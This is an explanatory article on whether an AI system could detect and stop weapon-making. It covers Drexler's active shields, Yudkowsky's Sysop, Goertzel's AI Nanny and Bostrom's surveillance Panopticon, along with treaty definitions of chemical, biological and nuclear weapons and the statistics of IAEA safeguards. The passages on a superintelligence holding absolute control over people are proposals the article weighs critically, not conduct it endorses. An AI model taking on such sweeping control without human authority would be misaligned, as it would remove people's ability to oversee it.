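# Could a powerful AI stop people from building weapons? Detection, physical enforcement and privacy

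## What an AI would have to do to prevent weapon-making

An enforcement AI is an AI system that an authority has charged with detecting and stopping forbidden weapon-making, and that can act physically to do so. No country has one that covers its whole territory. Current defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are treaties, inspections, export controls and police work, which depend heavily on people noticing signs of weapon-making. Since the 1980s, a handful of writers have asked whether machines could detect these signs and help stop the work. The answer depends partly on engineering, including what sensors can pick up and how often software misreads it. It also depends on politics, because everyone living under such a system would give up some privacy.

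Preventing weapon-making takes five steps, whether a human or a machine does the enforcing. The first is to set a rule that separates forbidden work from permitted work. The second is to observe what people are doing, using evidence that ranges from satellite pictures to order forms. The third is to judge whether that evidence shows a breach. The fourth is to stop the work, for example through a refused sale or a police raid. The fifth is to check that the other steps run as intended and that nobody uses them for another purpose.

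A company that makes DNA to order shows all five on a small scale. Its rule might be a list of dangerous sequences and a standard for acceptable customers. It observes the order, compares it with the list, and declines to ship if they match. An outside auditor then checks that the company neither approves dangerous orders nor rejects legitimate laboratories. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work. For example, the company might correctly identify a dangerous order, but only after shipping it.

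### What a weapon project needs

Every weapon project needs material, equipment, knowledge, people and time. An enforcer can look for any of these, but some are easier to detect than others. Knowledge is hard to detect because people can keep it in their heads or in files and copy it easily. Material has mass, and somebody has to mine, buy or make it. Equipment takes up room and uses power. People travel, talk and spend money, and the longer they work, the more chances they have to reveal what they are doing.

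Nuclear weapons are the easiest case for an enforcer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nobody can build an atomic bomb without a few kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either material is hard and costs a great deal. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The energy in a bomb is worth little compared with the cost of developing one. Michael Nielsen estimates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that a kilotonne of explosive yield equals roughly $50,000 of wholesale electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Much of the difficulty lies in getting the material, which gives enforcers a choke point, meaning a step that nearly every route to the weapon includes and that someone can watch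 or block.

Biological weapons projects are much harder to observe than nuclear ones. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann write in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that nuclear activity is large and fairly easy to verify, with useful data available even from satellites, while a biological project may involve only a few people in a small laboratory. They conclude that preventing biological attack would take monitoring on the scale of a pervasive surveillance state.

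Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. A military stockpile runs to many tonnes and needs a plant, storage and transport, all of which somebody might notice. But the plant can look like any other chemical works, and many of the ingredients are widely sold for lawful uses. A terrorist group needs far less than an army, so its smaller project is harder to notice.

Peterson and colleagues grant that growing surveillance has made it harder for terrorists to hide a weapons programme. But they note that the illegal drug trade still moves large quantities of goods and money around the world despite decades of policing, and that an unauthorised weapons laboratory could use the same channels. The comparison is imperfect because drugs, unlike a plague, have millions of willing buyers. Still, it suggests that automating current police work would not be enough, and that an enforcement AI would have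 to do much better than existing police forces.

### Three roles for AI

AI could help prevent weapon-making in three ways. The most modest is a language model that refuses to give dangerous help, which limits access to knowledge only when people ask that particular model. The second is software in machines and at suppliers that checks the customer and the requested product, and blocks the order if either looks suspicious. This limits access to material and equipment. The most ambitious is a system that watches a whole territory and intervenes wherever it finds forbidden work, including work that bypasses the first two safeguards.

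Bostrom argues that the modest roles would not be enough on their own. He thinks withholding dangerous information is at best a temporary measure, because other people will rediscover it. He is more favorable to restricting materials and instruments, and suggests that a few closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. But such restrictions are less effective if the ingredients are already everywhere or too many parts of the economy need them, and deterrence fails against anyone who does not mind being caught. He treats surveillance, combined with the means to stop people in the act, as the more general remedy.

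The argument by elimination is sound for the worst imaginable technology, but it does not establish that known weapons require the most ambitious role. Fissile material, unlike window glass, is hard to obtain. Where a choke point exists, an enforcer that guards it well may have little need to monitor people's homes.

### From active shields to the AI Nanny

The idea of an automatic guardian is older than today's AI. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, proposed "active shields" against assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves without limit. A wall would not hold them off for ever, so he wanted defensive machines spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous ones, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria.

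Peterson and colleagues later described a decentralised version of the active shield, a network of watchers that also watch each other and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctions. They present it as a defence against attack, which they consider much more achievable than preventing one. Drexler's shield therefore addresses a slightly different problem from preventing weapon-making, since it can work even if a workshop stays hidden, as long as it destroys the weapons that come out. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* still develops the idea under the name "multipolar active shields", where "multipolar" means that no single party holds the power.

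Drexler's book also contained a design that needs almost no surveillance. In the sealed assembler laboratory, as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes it, a researcher could build anything at all, even something deliberately dangerous, inside a microscopic space behind a wall about a centimetre thick. Only information could get out. Nobody would have to judge the researcher's intentions, because the wall would hold in every case. (The information might itself be the dangerous product, of course, so the design moves part of the problem and does not remove it.)

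Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, discussed something far more centralised, which he called the Sysop after the system operator who runs a shared computer. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post that recalls a talk he gave to five listeners, describes a proposal to build a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs. Yudkowsky's own words from the period are more guarded, and they deserve more weight than a recollection more than twenty years later. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a mailing-list post from 2002 or earlier, he called the Sysop Scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He wrote that unrestricted technology for everyone might turn out to threaten nobody, and that the first friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed a Sysop. This suggests that he was sketching a possible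 solution to show that one existed, and that he left the choice of rule and enforcer to a machine that nobody yet knew how to build.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, comes closer to a specification. The AI Nanny would be smarter than people, but not overwhelmingly so. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would also control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny is meant to delay the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would transform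 the world beyond prediction. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that would delay it forever.

Goertzel's case rests on five premises. The first is that nobody can practicably halt technological progress. The second is that progress lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and the third is that it outpaces humanity's ability to monitor what everyone is doing. The fourth is that building a Nanny is much easier than building an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable, which is why the Nanny would operate for a limited time.

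The first problem is that Goertzel's rule covers much more than weapons. His Nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. These might include a rival AI, a jamming device or a new kind of encryption. The safeguard about majority opinion depends on the system's own estimate of what people would think of things they have not heard about. Goertzel admits that specifying the goals precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", but argues that the Nanny should be compared with the alternatives.

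Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*. Goertzel replied that a system whose intelligence stays roughly fixed avoids the hardest of those problems, which is keeping its goals stable while it rebuilds itself. That reply has some force, but programmers would still have to write down the right goals in the first place.

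### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen regards Bostrom's 2019 paper as the first in-depth analysis of the danger of ungovernable inventions, though other authors had discussed it earlier. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics doesn't allow this, but nobody knew that in advance.

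The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present one, and it has three features:

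- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
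- People have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Preventive policing means stopping a forbidden act before it is completed, whereas ordinary criminal justice mostly punishes people afterwards. It matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, can cause it. A more destructive weapon can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years without stronger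 controls.

A domestic enforcement AI could not address all of Bostrom's other categories of vulnerability. Some arise because powerful states have incentives to use destructive technology, and a government can watch its citizens perfectly without restraining itself. Bostrom suspects that better internal control might even make conflict between states worse. Stopping states from building weapons requires some form of global governance. This is a large exception to what a domestic AI could prevent, since states have built nearly all nuclear weapons.

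### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive preventive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Most of the time nothing further happens.

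If the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer to ask for an explanation or a better view. If that does not resolve the suspicion, the officer can send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the wearer is arrested or otherwise penalized. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

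Bostrom's proposal gives the AI a much smaller job than the AI Nanny has. The AI observes and makes a first judgement. Humans make the second judgement and order any intervention, so the first consequence of a false alarm for the wearer is a conversation. The system can therefore act no faster than its officers, and it needs enough of them to review everything the software flags. Bostrom says rather little about which acts the system should stop. He wants a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. People can easily agree to condemn the destruction of a city, but it is much harder to agree about an ambiguous experiment carried out two years earlier.

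Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, the world has a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledges that strengthening them carries serious dangers, including despotism, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". Nielsen likewise reads the Panopticon as an extreme measure, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent, and he suspects that there are other solutions.

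Waiting for the danger to become obvious, however, may leave too little time to build a reliable system. Bostrom estimates that building one would take many years, while the warning before a catastrophe might be hours or days. He therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused, but concedes that a dormant surveillance system could itself make oppression more likely. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking its buyers.

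Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilise a considerable part of the Type-1 range, but he gives no detection or error rates to support this. He says that whether such a system could catch someone in time depends partly on how long the dangerous act takes and how observable it is. A project that lasts years gives an enforcer many chances to notice it and time to investigate carefully, whereas a technology that someone could use within an afternoon would require a response in minutes. A nuclear plant is also much easier to observe than a small biological laboratory.

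An AI would also have to distinguish weapon-making from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit. More cameras do not necessarily help. A sensor above a laboratory bench may record the same instruments and hand movements whether the worker is studying a disease to cure it or to spread it. Software can separate the two only if it can observe a difference, in the product, the quantity, the customer or the worker's plans, and only if the rule defines which of those differences counts.

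## Deciding what counts as a forbidden weapon

The order "prevent people from making weapons" is too vague for a machine to apply. A police officer given that order would fill the gaps with common sense, and would leave butchers' knives and army barracks alone. For software, someone must decide beforehand which objects count as weapons, who may own them anyway, and how far a project must go before it counts as making one. Governments have spent decades negotiating answers for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their treaties are the obvious place for the designers of an enforcement AI to start.

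### What the treaties ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. These chemicals and their ingredients, known as precursors, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, whether a substance is lawful depends on what someone holds it for.

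The convention permits peaceful uses (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, but Article I, in the Alva Myrdal Centre's copy of the treaty, bans riot control agents "as a method of warfare". A system that recognised a tear gas canister on camera would also have to determine whether the person holding it was policing a riot or fighting a war, and people might well disagree about that in a city under siege.

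The wording also prohibits by default. Taken literally, it makes a bottle of bleach a weapon unless its owner has a lawful purpose for it. Human inspectors presume a lawful purpose without thinking about it, but a machine would need to be instructed to presume one.

To make inspection workable, the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or could easily do so, and have little or no lawful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, but industry may produce them in bulk. The Schedules determine which chemicals inspectors monitor, but they don't determine which ones the treaty bans, and OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

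The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The treaty has no such lists. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed for hostile use of those agents, and its members have disagreed about what that covers. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says the United States objected when another country reserved the right to decide this for itself. The United States argued that the ban covers items whose design shows they could have no other use, or items that somebody intended to be capable of hostile use. The ICRC says few items would meet those criteria.

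Nuclear weapons come under a different kind of rule, which depends on who has the weapon and on a date, rather than on the weapon's purpose. In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each state without nuclear weapons promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The promise does not apply to the five states that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty does not define "nuclear weapon" or "manufacture".

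### Why lists fall behind

Lists are easy for machines to apply because whether a chemical is on Schedule 1 does not depend on anybody's state of mind. But a list can only include chemicals that somebody already knows about.

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, which was on none of the Schedules. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered reports of such agents in 2011, but nobody had information that could confirm them. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposals, and on 27 November 2019 the member states approved the joint proposal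 and an amended version of Russia's. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning (OPCW, 2019).

That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was also on none of the lists. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

As Chemistry World pointed out, the Salisbury attack already broke the convention, as did the use of chlorine in Syria, because the ban covers any chemical used as a weapon. The new entries gave the OPCW the right to monitor the chemicals they list. States may hold small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the OPCW tracks these amounts to the milligram. A missing entry hardly matters to a court, which judges after the event, but it matters a great deal for an enforcement AI, which has to notice the chemical before anyone uses it.

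Drafters can reduce the problem by listing whole families of related chemicals, including members that nobody has yet made, but they then have to decide how wide each family should be. The two families in the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal covered an estimated 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, a count that Kelle says leaves out some variants. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven. Critics of the wider version, including Russia, said it might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and academic researchers doubted that either proposal covered enough types of agent. A list therefore also depends on human judgement, but the drafters exercise it in advance, so a machine can apply the list without repeating the argument.

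### Software that recognises controlled chemicals

Customs officers already face this problem. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls, lists 89 chemical weapons precursors individually. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) explain in *Expanding the Australia Group’s chemical weapons precursors control list* that this suits officers without training in chemistry, who can compare a name or registry number but cannot tell whether a molecule belongs to a chemical family.

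A list of individual chemicals, such as the Australia Group's, has narrow coverage. The first entry in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention alone covers a family of more than two million chemicals. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of a precursor that is covered by a family entry in the Schedules but is not on the Australia Group's list. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to this precursor because it had trouble obtaining one on the list.

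The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool is a prototype that checks chemicals against control lists. An officer types in the name or registry number from an export form. The software converts this into a molecular structure and standardises it, so that different salts and other variants of one chemical come out the same. It then compares the structure with a database of individually listed chemicals and the general patterns that define families, and within a few seconds shows the officer which lists, if any, cover the chemical. Because the tool compares structures rather than names, it can catch a chemical that belongs to a listed family but did not exist when the drafters wrote the list. The OPCW's own reference work instead lists chemicals one by one. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that the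 2024 edition of that work contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals, all of which member states had declared by the end of 2023.

According to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), the database covered eight control lists by May 2023. Tests in 2022 showed that the software could work quickly under the right circumstances but was not ready for front-line officers. It could not pick out the relevant details from an export form or process a batch of queries automatically. It also failed to convert some names and numbers, so testers had to look chemicals up in outside databases first. These are ordinary engineering problems, and today's language models could probably help at least with reading the forms.

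Even a flawless version would show only whether a list covers the chemical on the form. It would not show whether the drum's contents match the form, what the buyer plans to do with them, or whether an unlisted chemical is dangerous. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of a weapons project.

### Chlorine in three places

Chlorine shows the difference between a rule based on a list and one based on purpose. Suppose a waterworks keeps chlorine to disinfect drinking water, a swimming-pool supplier keeps it for sale, and an armed group has a few cylinders in a shed. Chlorine is on none of the three Schedules, so a list check would clear all three holders. If the authorities added it, the same check would flag all of them, along with every other water company and pool supplier in the country. The authorities would then have to exempt the lawful users, and they could identify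 those users only by judging what each holder wants the chlorine for.

The general purpose criterion does separate the three. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it in warfare, terrorism or any other act intended to harm people or animals. The waterworks is easy to judge because, although it may hold tonnes of chlorine, the amount fits the number of people it serves.

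The pool supplier is a harder case. If his stock is several times larger than usual, he might have a secret customer, or he might have bought in bulk at a discount before the summer. And if he agreed to supply somebody he knew was planning an attack, the cylinders set aside for that buyer would arguably become chemical weapons immediately, even though no sensor in the storeroom would detect a change.

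Even the armed group, which looks like the simplest case, could hold some of its cylinders lawfully. If it controls a town, it may be running the waterworks, and the same people could be guarding both the lawful cylinders and the unlawful ones.

Some attackers have used chlorine produced for lawful purposes. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), describes how the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force in Sri Lanka, ran low on conventional munitions in 1990 and attacked a fort with chlorine from a nearby paper mill. Al-Qaeda in Iraq later seized lorries that were bringing chlorine to Baghdad for water purification. EUISS calls this "opportunistic use", in which the attackers do not develop or produce a weapon. An AI watching for weapon-making would have had very little to detect. The attacks in Iraq stopped after the government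 halted the chlorine transports, which it could do without judging anyone's intentions, but this also delayed chlorine that Baghdad needed for its water.

### Hard cases

A laboratory developing a vaccine against a deadly disease usually has to work with the organism that causes it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows this if the types and quantities of organisms have a peaceful justification. Quantity is often a useful clue with chemicals, but it is a weaker one with living organisms because they multiply. The type may not help either, since an attacker might want the same pathogen. A reviewer then has to judge what the researchers plan to do, using only indirect evidence such as records, funding and openness to visitors.

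Some research is ambiguous even when everybody knows what the researchers plan to do and why. Scientists disagree, for example, about whether anyone should make a virus more transmissible to learn which natural mutations to watch for. The dispute is over whether the benefit justifies the risk, and a machine could not determine which side is right from the treaty's word "justification".

A civil enrichment plant raises the concentration of the fissile isotope in uranium so that it can fuel a reactor. The same process, taken further, yields material for a bomb. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but it sets no limit on enrichment. If governments agreed on a limit, an AI could apply it fairly easily. Without one, a state may be able to build far more capacity than its reactors need without breaking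 the treaty, provided it keeps the material under inspection. It could then withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Whoever writes the AI's rule would therefore have to choose whether it should act when a state has the capacity to make a bomb or wait for signs that the state has decided to make one. Acting on capacity would forbid some of what the treaty permits, while waiting might leave very little time to intervene.

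States' existing arsenals cause a different problem, because an AI told simply that nuclear weapons are forbidden would have to treat the American and Russian stockpiles as the worst violations. Its designers could write in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five states, but that wouldn't cover the other four nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and so never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal. The exemption may not be permanent either, since Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no group of states, though a member may keep a single small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. An enforcement AI would therefore need different exemptions for different weapons, and the government operating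 it would have an interest in writing them in its own favor.

Weapons improvised from household goods are at the other end of the scale. Legally, even a small quantity of a common product can be a chemical weapon if somebody means to injure people with its toxicity. A list of possible ingredients would include much of what a supermarket sells. A law requiring 3D printers to block gun parts raises a similar problem, because it has to avoid banning ordinary pipes and springs. One option is to limit the AI to stopping weapons that could kill very many people and leave smaller attacks to the police. That seems a sensible limit for a system with such intrusive powers, and it fits the catastrophes that worry Bostrom. But somebody would have to choose the minimum number of deaths, and some attacks below it would still be terrible.

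### Whether a more capable AI would settle the matter

A more capable AI would remove some of the difficulty. It could estimate the toxicity of an unlisted chemical, which might have drawn attention to an agent like the one used in Salisbury. It could also help judge purpose by comparing a supplier's purchases with its sales, or a laboratory's orders with its published research. Officials rely on lists partly because judging purpose properly for every shipment would take too much labour. If AI greatly reduced that labour, an authority could apply something close to the general purpose criterion far more widely than anyone does today.

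A government may build an enrichment plant to keep its options open, without having decided whether it wants a bomb. In that case there is no secret intention for an AI to discover, however intelligent it is.

Intelligence cannot replace access either. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts. The organisation's head repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready, but Kelle records that the visit never took place. In the Salisbury case, independent laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical, but governments kept arguing about who was responsible. An AI might have provided better evidence on that question, but states that reject its findings could reject its evidence too.

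The remaining disagreements, such as whether five states may keep nuclear weapons or how much risk a vaccine laboratory may run, are not about facts. People have to make these decisions and defend them. A capable AI would mainly apply the decisions more consistently, which is valuable if it holds the government's own laboratories to the same standard as everyone else's. But it would apply bad decisions just as consistently. If drafters defined a chemical family too broadly, a customs officer might let an obviously harmless shipment through, while an automated system could stop every such shipment in the country on the same morning. Giving the AI discretion to make exceptions would help, but it might then stretch the rule in ways its drafters never intended.

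The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a workable compromise, since it uses lists for routine checks and a purpose test for the ban itself. An enforcement AI could check lists and numerical limits automatically, then gather evidence about purpose and pass doubtful cases to people accountable for the decision. The rule would also have to specify what happens to a shipment or an experiment while they decide. Holding back a waterworks' chlorine for a week could leave a town without safe drinking water, but delaying an experiment on an unfamiliar pathogen for a week would usually do much less harm than wrongly allowing it.

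## Watching nuclear material and facilities

Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way. They check quantities against fixed limits and refer anything they cannot explain to officials and diplomats. They can do this because bomb material is so hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want, so a plant has to enrich it. Plutonium, the other possible material, occurs in nature only in traces, so operators produce it by irradiating uranium in a reactor. They then extract it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

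Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing either give off detectable emissions or need large plants. Assembling the weapon is much harder to observe, because it may take only a small laboratory or a few scattered ones. Governments have therefore concentrated on monitoring the material. If somebody obtains enough of it unnoticed, an enforcer has few good chances to catch them during the remaining steps.

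The number of known places to watch is fairly small. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, made nearly 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic press report on the agency's annual statement. An enforcement AI guarding these sites would have to watch a few thousand buildings closely, a far smaller job than watching several billion people. It would also have to look for undeclared plants, which has proved much harder.

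### How safeguards work

Under the IAEA's system of checks, known as safeguards, a state tells the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, and describes the layout and how material will move through it. The operator divides the plant into areas where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves, keeps records of each batch, and periodically takes inventory. The national authority then sends accounts of the material to the IAEA.

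Inspectors check that the building matches its declared design and that the operator's records match the national reports. Then they count, weigh and measure the nuclear material. With some instruments, they can identify the material from its radiation without opening the container. Other tests need a small sample, which they send to a laboratory in Austria. Spent fuel makes the water in a storage pool glow blue, and inspectors can look at this glow through a special viewer to tell real fuel from other objects.

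Inspectors rarely measure everything. The IAEA's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* lists two standard chances of detecting a loss through accounting checks, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). Suppose a store holds 300 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody has emptied four of them. Inspectors must measure 131 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, or 17 to have a 20 per cent chance. Even the lower chance may deter a government that would face severe consequences if caught, but machines that could measure every container cheaply would remove the need to rely on samples.

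Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a reactor lets inspectors accept that the fuel inside is unchanged until the operator next opens it, which may be 18 months later. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Neither device physically stops anyone. Inspectors can see from a broken seal that somebody has opened a container, and they or their governments must then decide what to do.

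Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the swipes to laboratories, where some instruments can analyse a few trillionths of a gram. Such traces may show that a plant has handled material the state never declared. An optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to more places and requires states to supply more information, including on their exports of reactor-grade graphite and heavy water. Analysts at the agency use all this information to map the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire weapon material. They do not try to judge whether its government wants a bomb, which is the hardest question that a purpose-based rule raises.

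### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect that material has suddenly gone missing. The table takes its quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and its detection goals from the 2001 edition.

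| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
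| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested its methods and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The IAEA wants detection times to roughly match conversion times, but for metal the detection time is about three weeks longer. A state that had prepared everything else could therefore finish the components before the inspectors' deadline. Continuous monitoring by software could narrow that gap without sending more inspectors.

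The agency applies these goals in states where it has not been able to conclude that there is no hidden nuclear activity, and may allow itself more time in others. It still uses the one-month figure, and reminded Iran of it in a letter of 30 July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that in June 2026 inspectors had still been unable to examine the Iranian sites affected by the previous year's war.

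### The balance equation

Material accountancy, the comparison of measured stocks with the books, rests on one subtraction:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and has 109 kg at the next stocktaking, 1 kg is unaccounted for. At a reactor, where the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, the difference should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it almost never is, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain.

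At a large reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for closing the material balance means a standard error of 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg (1.645 standard errors) seems to be missing. A real loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, to exceed that threshold 95 per cent of the time.

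A loss of 8 kg, which the agency considers enough for one weapon, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent, the rate with no loss, to about 6 per cent. Detecting that loss with 95 per cent probability from the annual balance alone would require a standard error of roughly 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plant's output.

The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. Other plants are easier to measure, and the expected uncertainty for uranium enrichment is 0.2 per cent. But no analyst, human or AI, can recover information that the instruments never recorded. AI might help estimate the material stuck inside the equipment. Operators mostly use models for this, and the models are less accurate than their ordinary measurements.

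Balancing the accounts more often also helps. If the same plant did this every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and a 1 per cent error would be less than 7 kg. Inspectors could then detect a sudden loss of 22 kg within weeks, as reliably as they could detect a loss of 263 kg over a year. In a version of this that the IAEA calls near real time accountancy, operators share detailed stock data almost as soon as they record them. An AI could monitor these data from many plants at once.

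But frequent checks have drawbacks. With twelve tests a year and a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent even if nobody takes anything. Inspectors could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more real losses. It would also be hard to keep the error to 1 per cent over a month, because the material still inside the equipment matters more when the total is smaller. Small, repeated losses might also never trigger a monthly alarm. Inspectors look for these by adding up the monthly differences, which works well when errors are random but badly when a scale always reads slightly wrong, because that error grows with the total.

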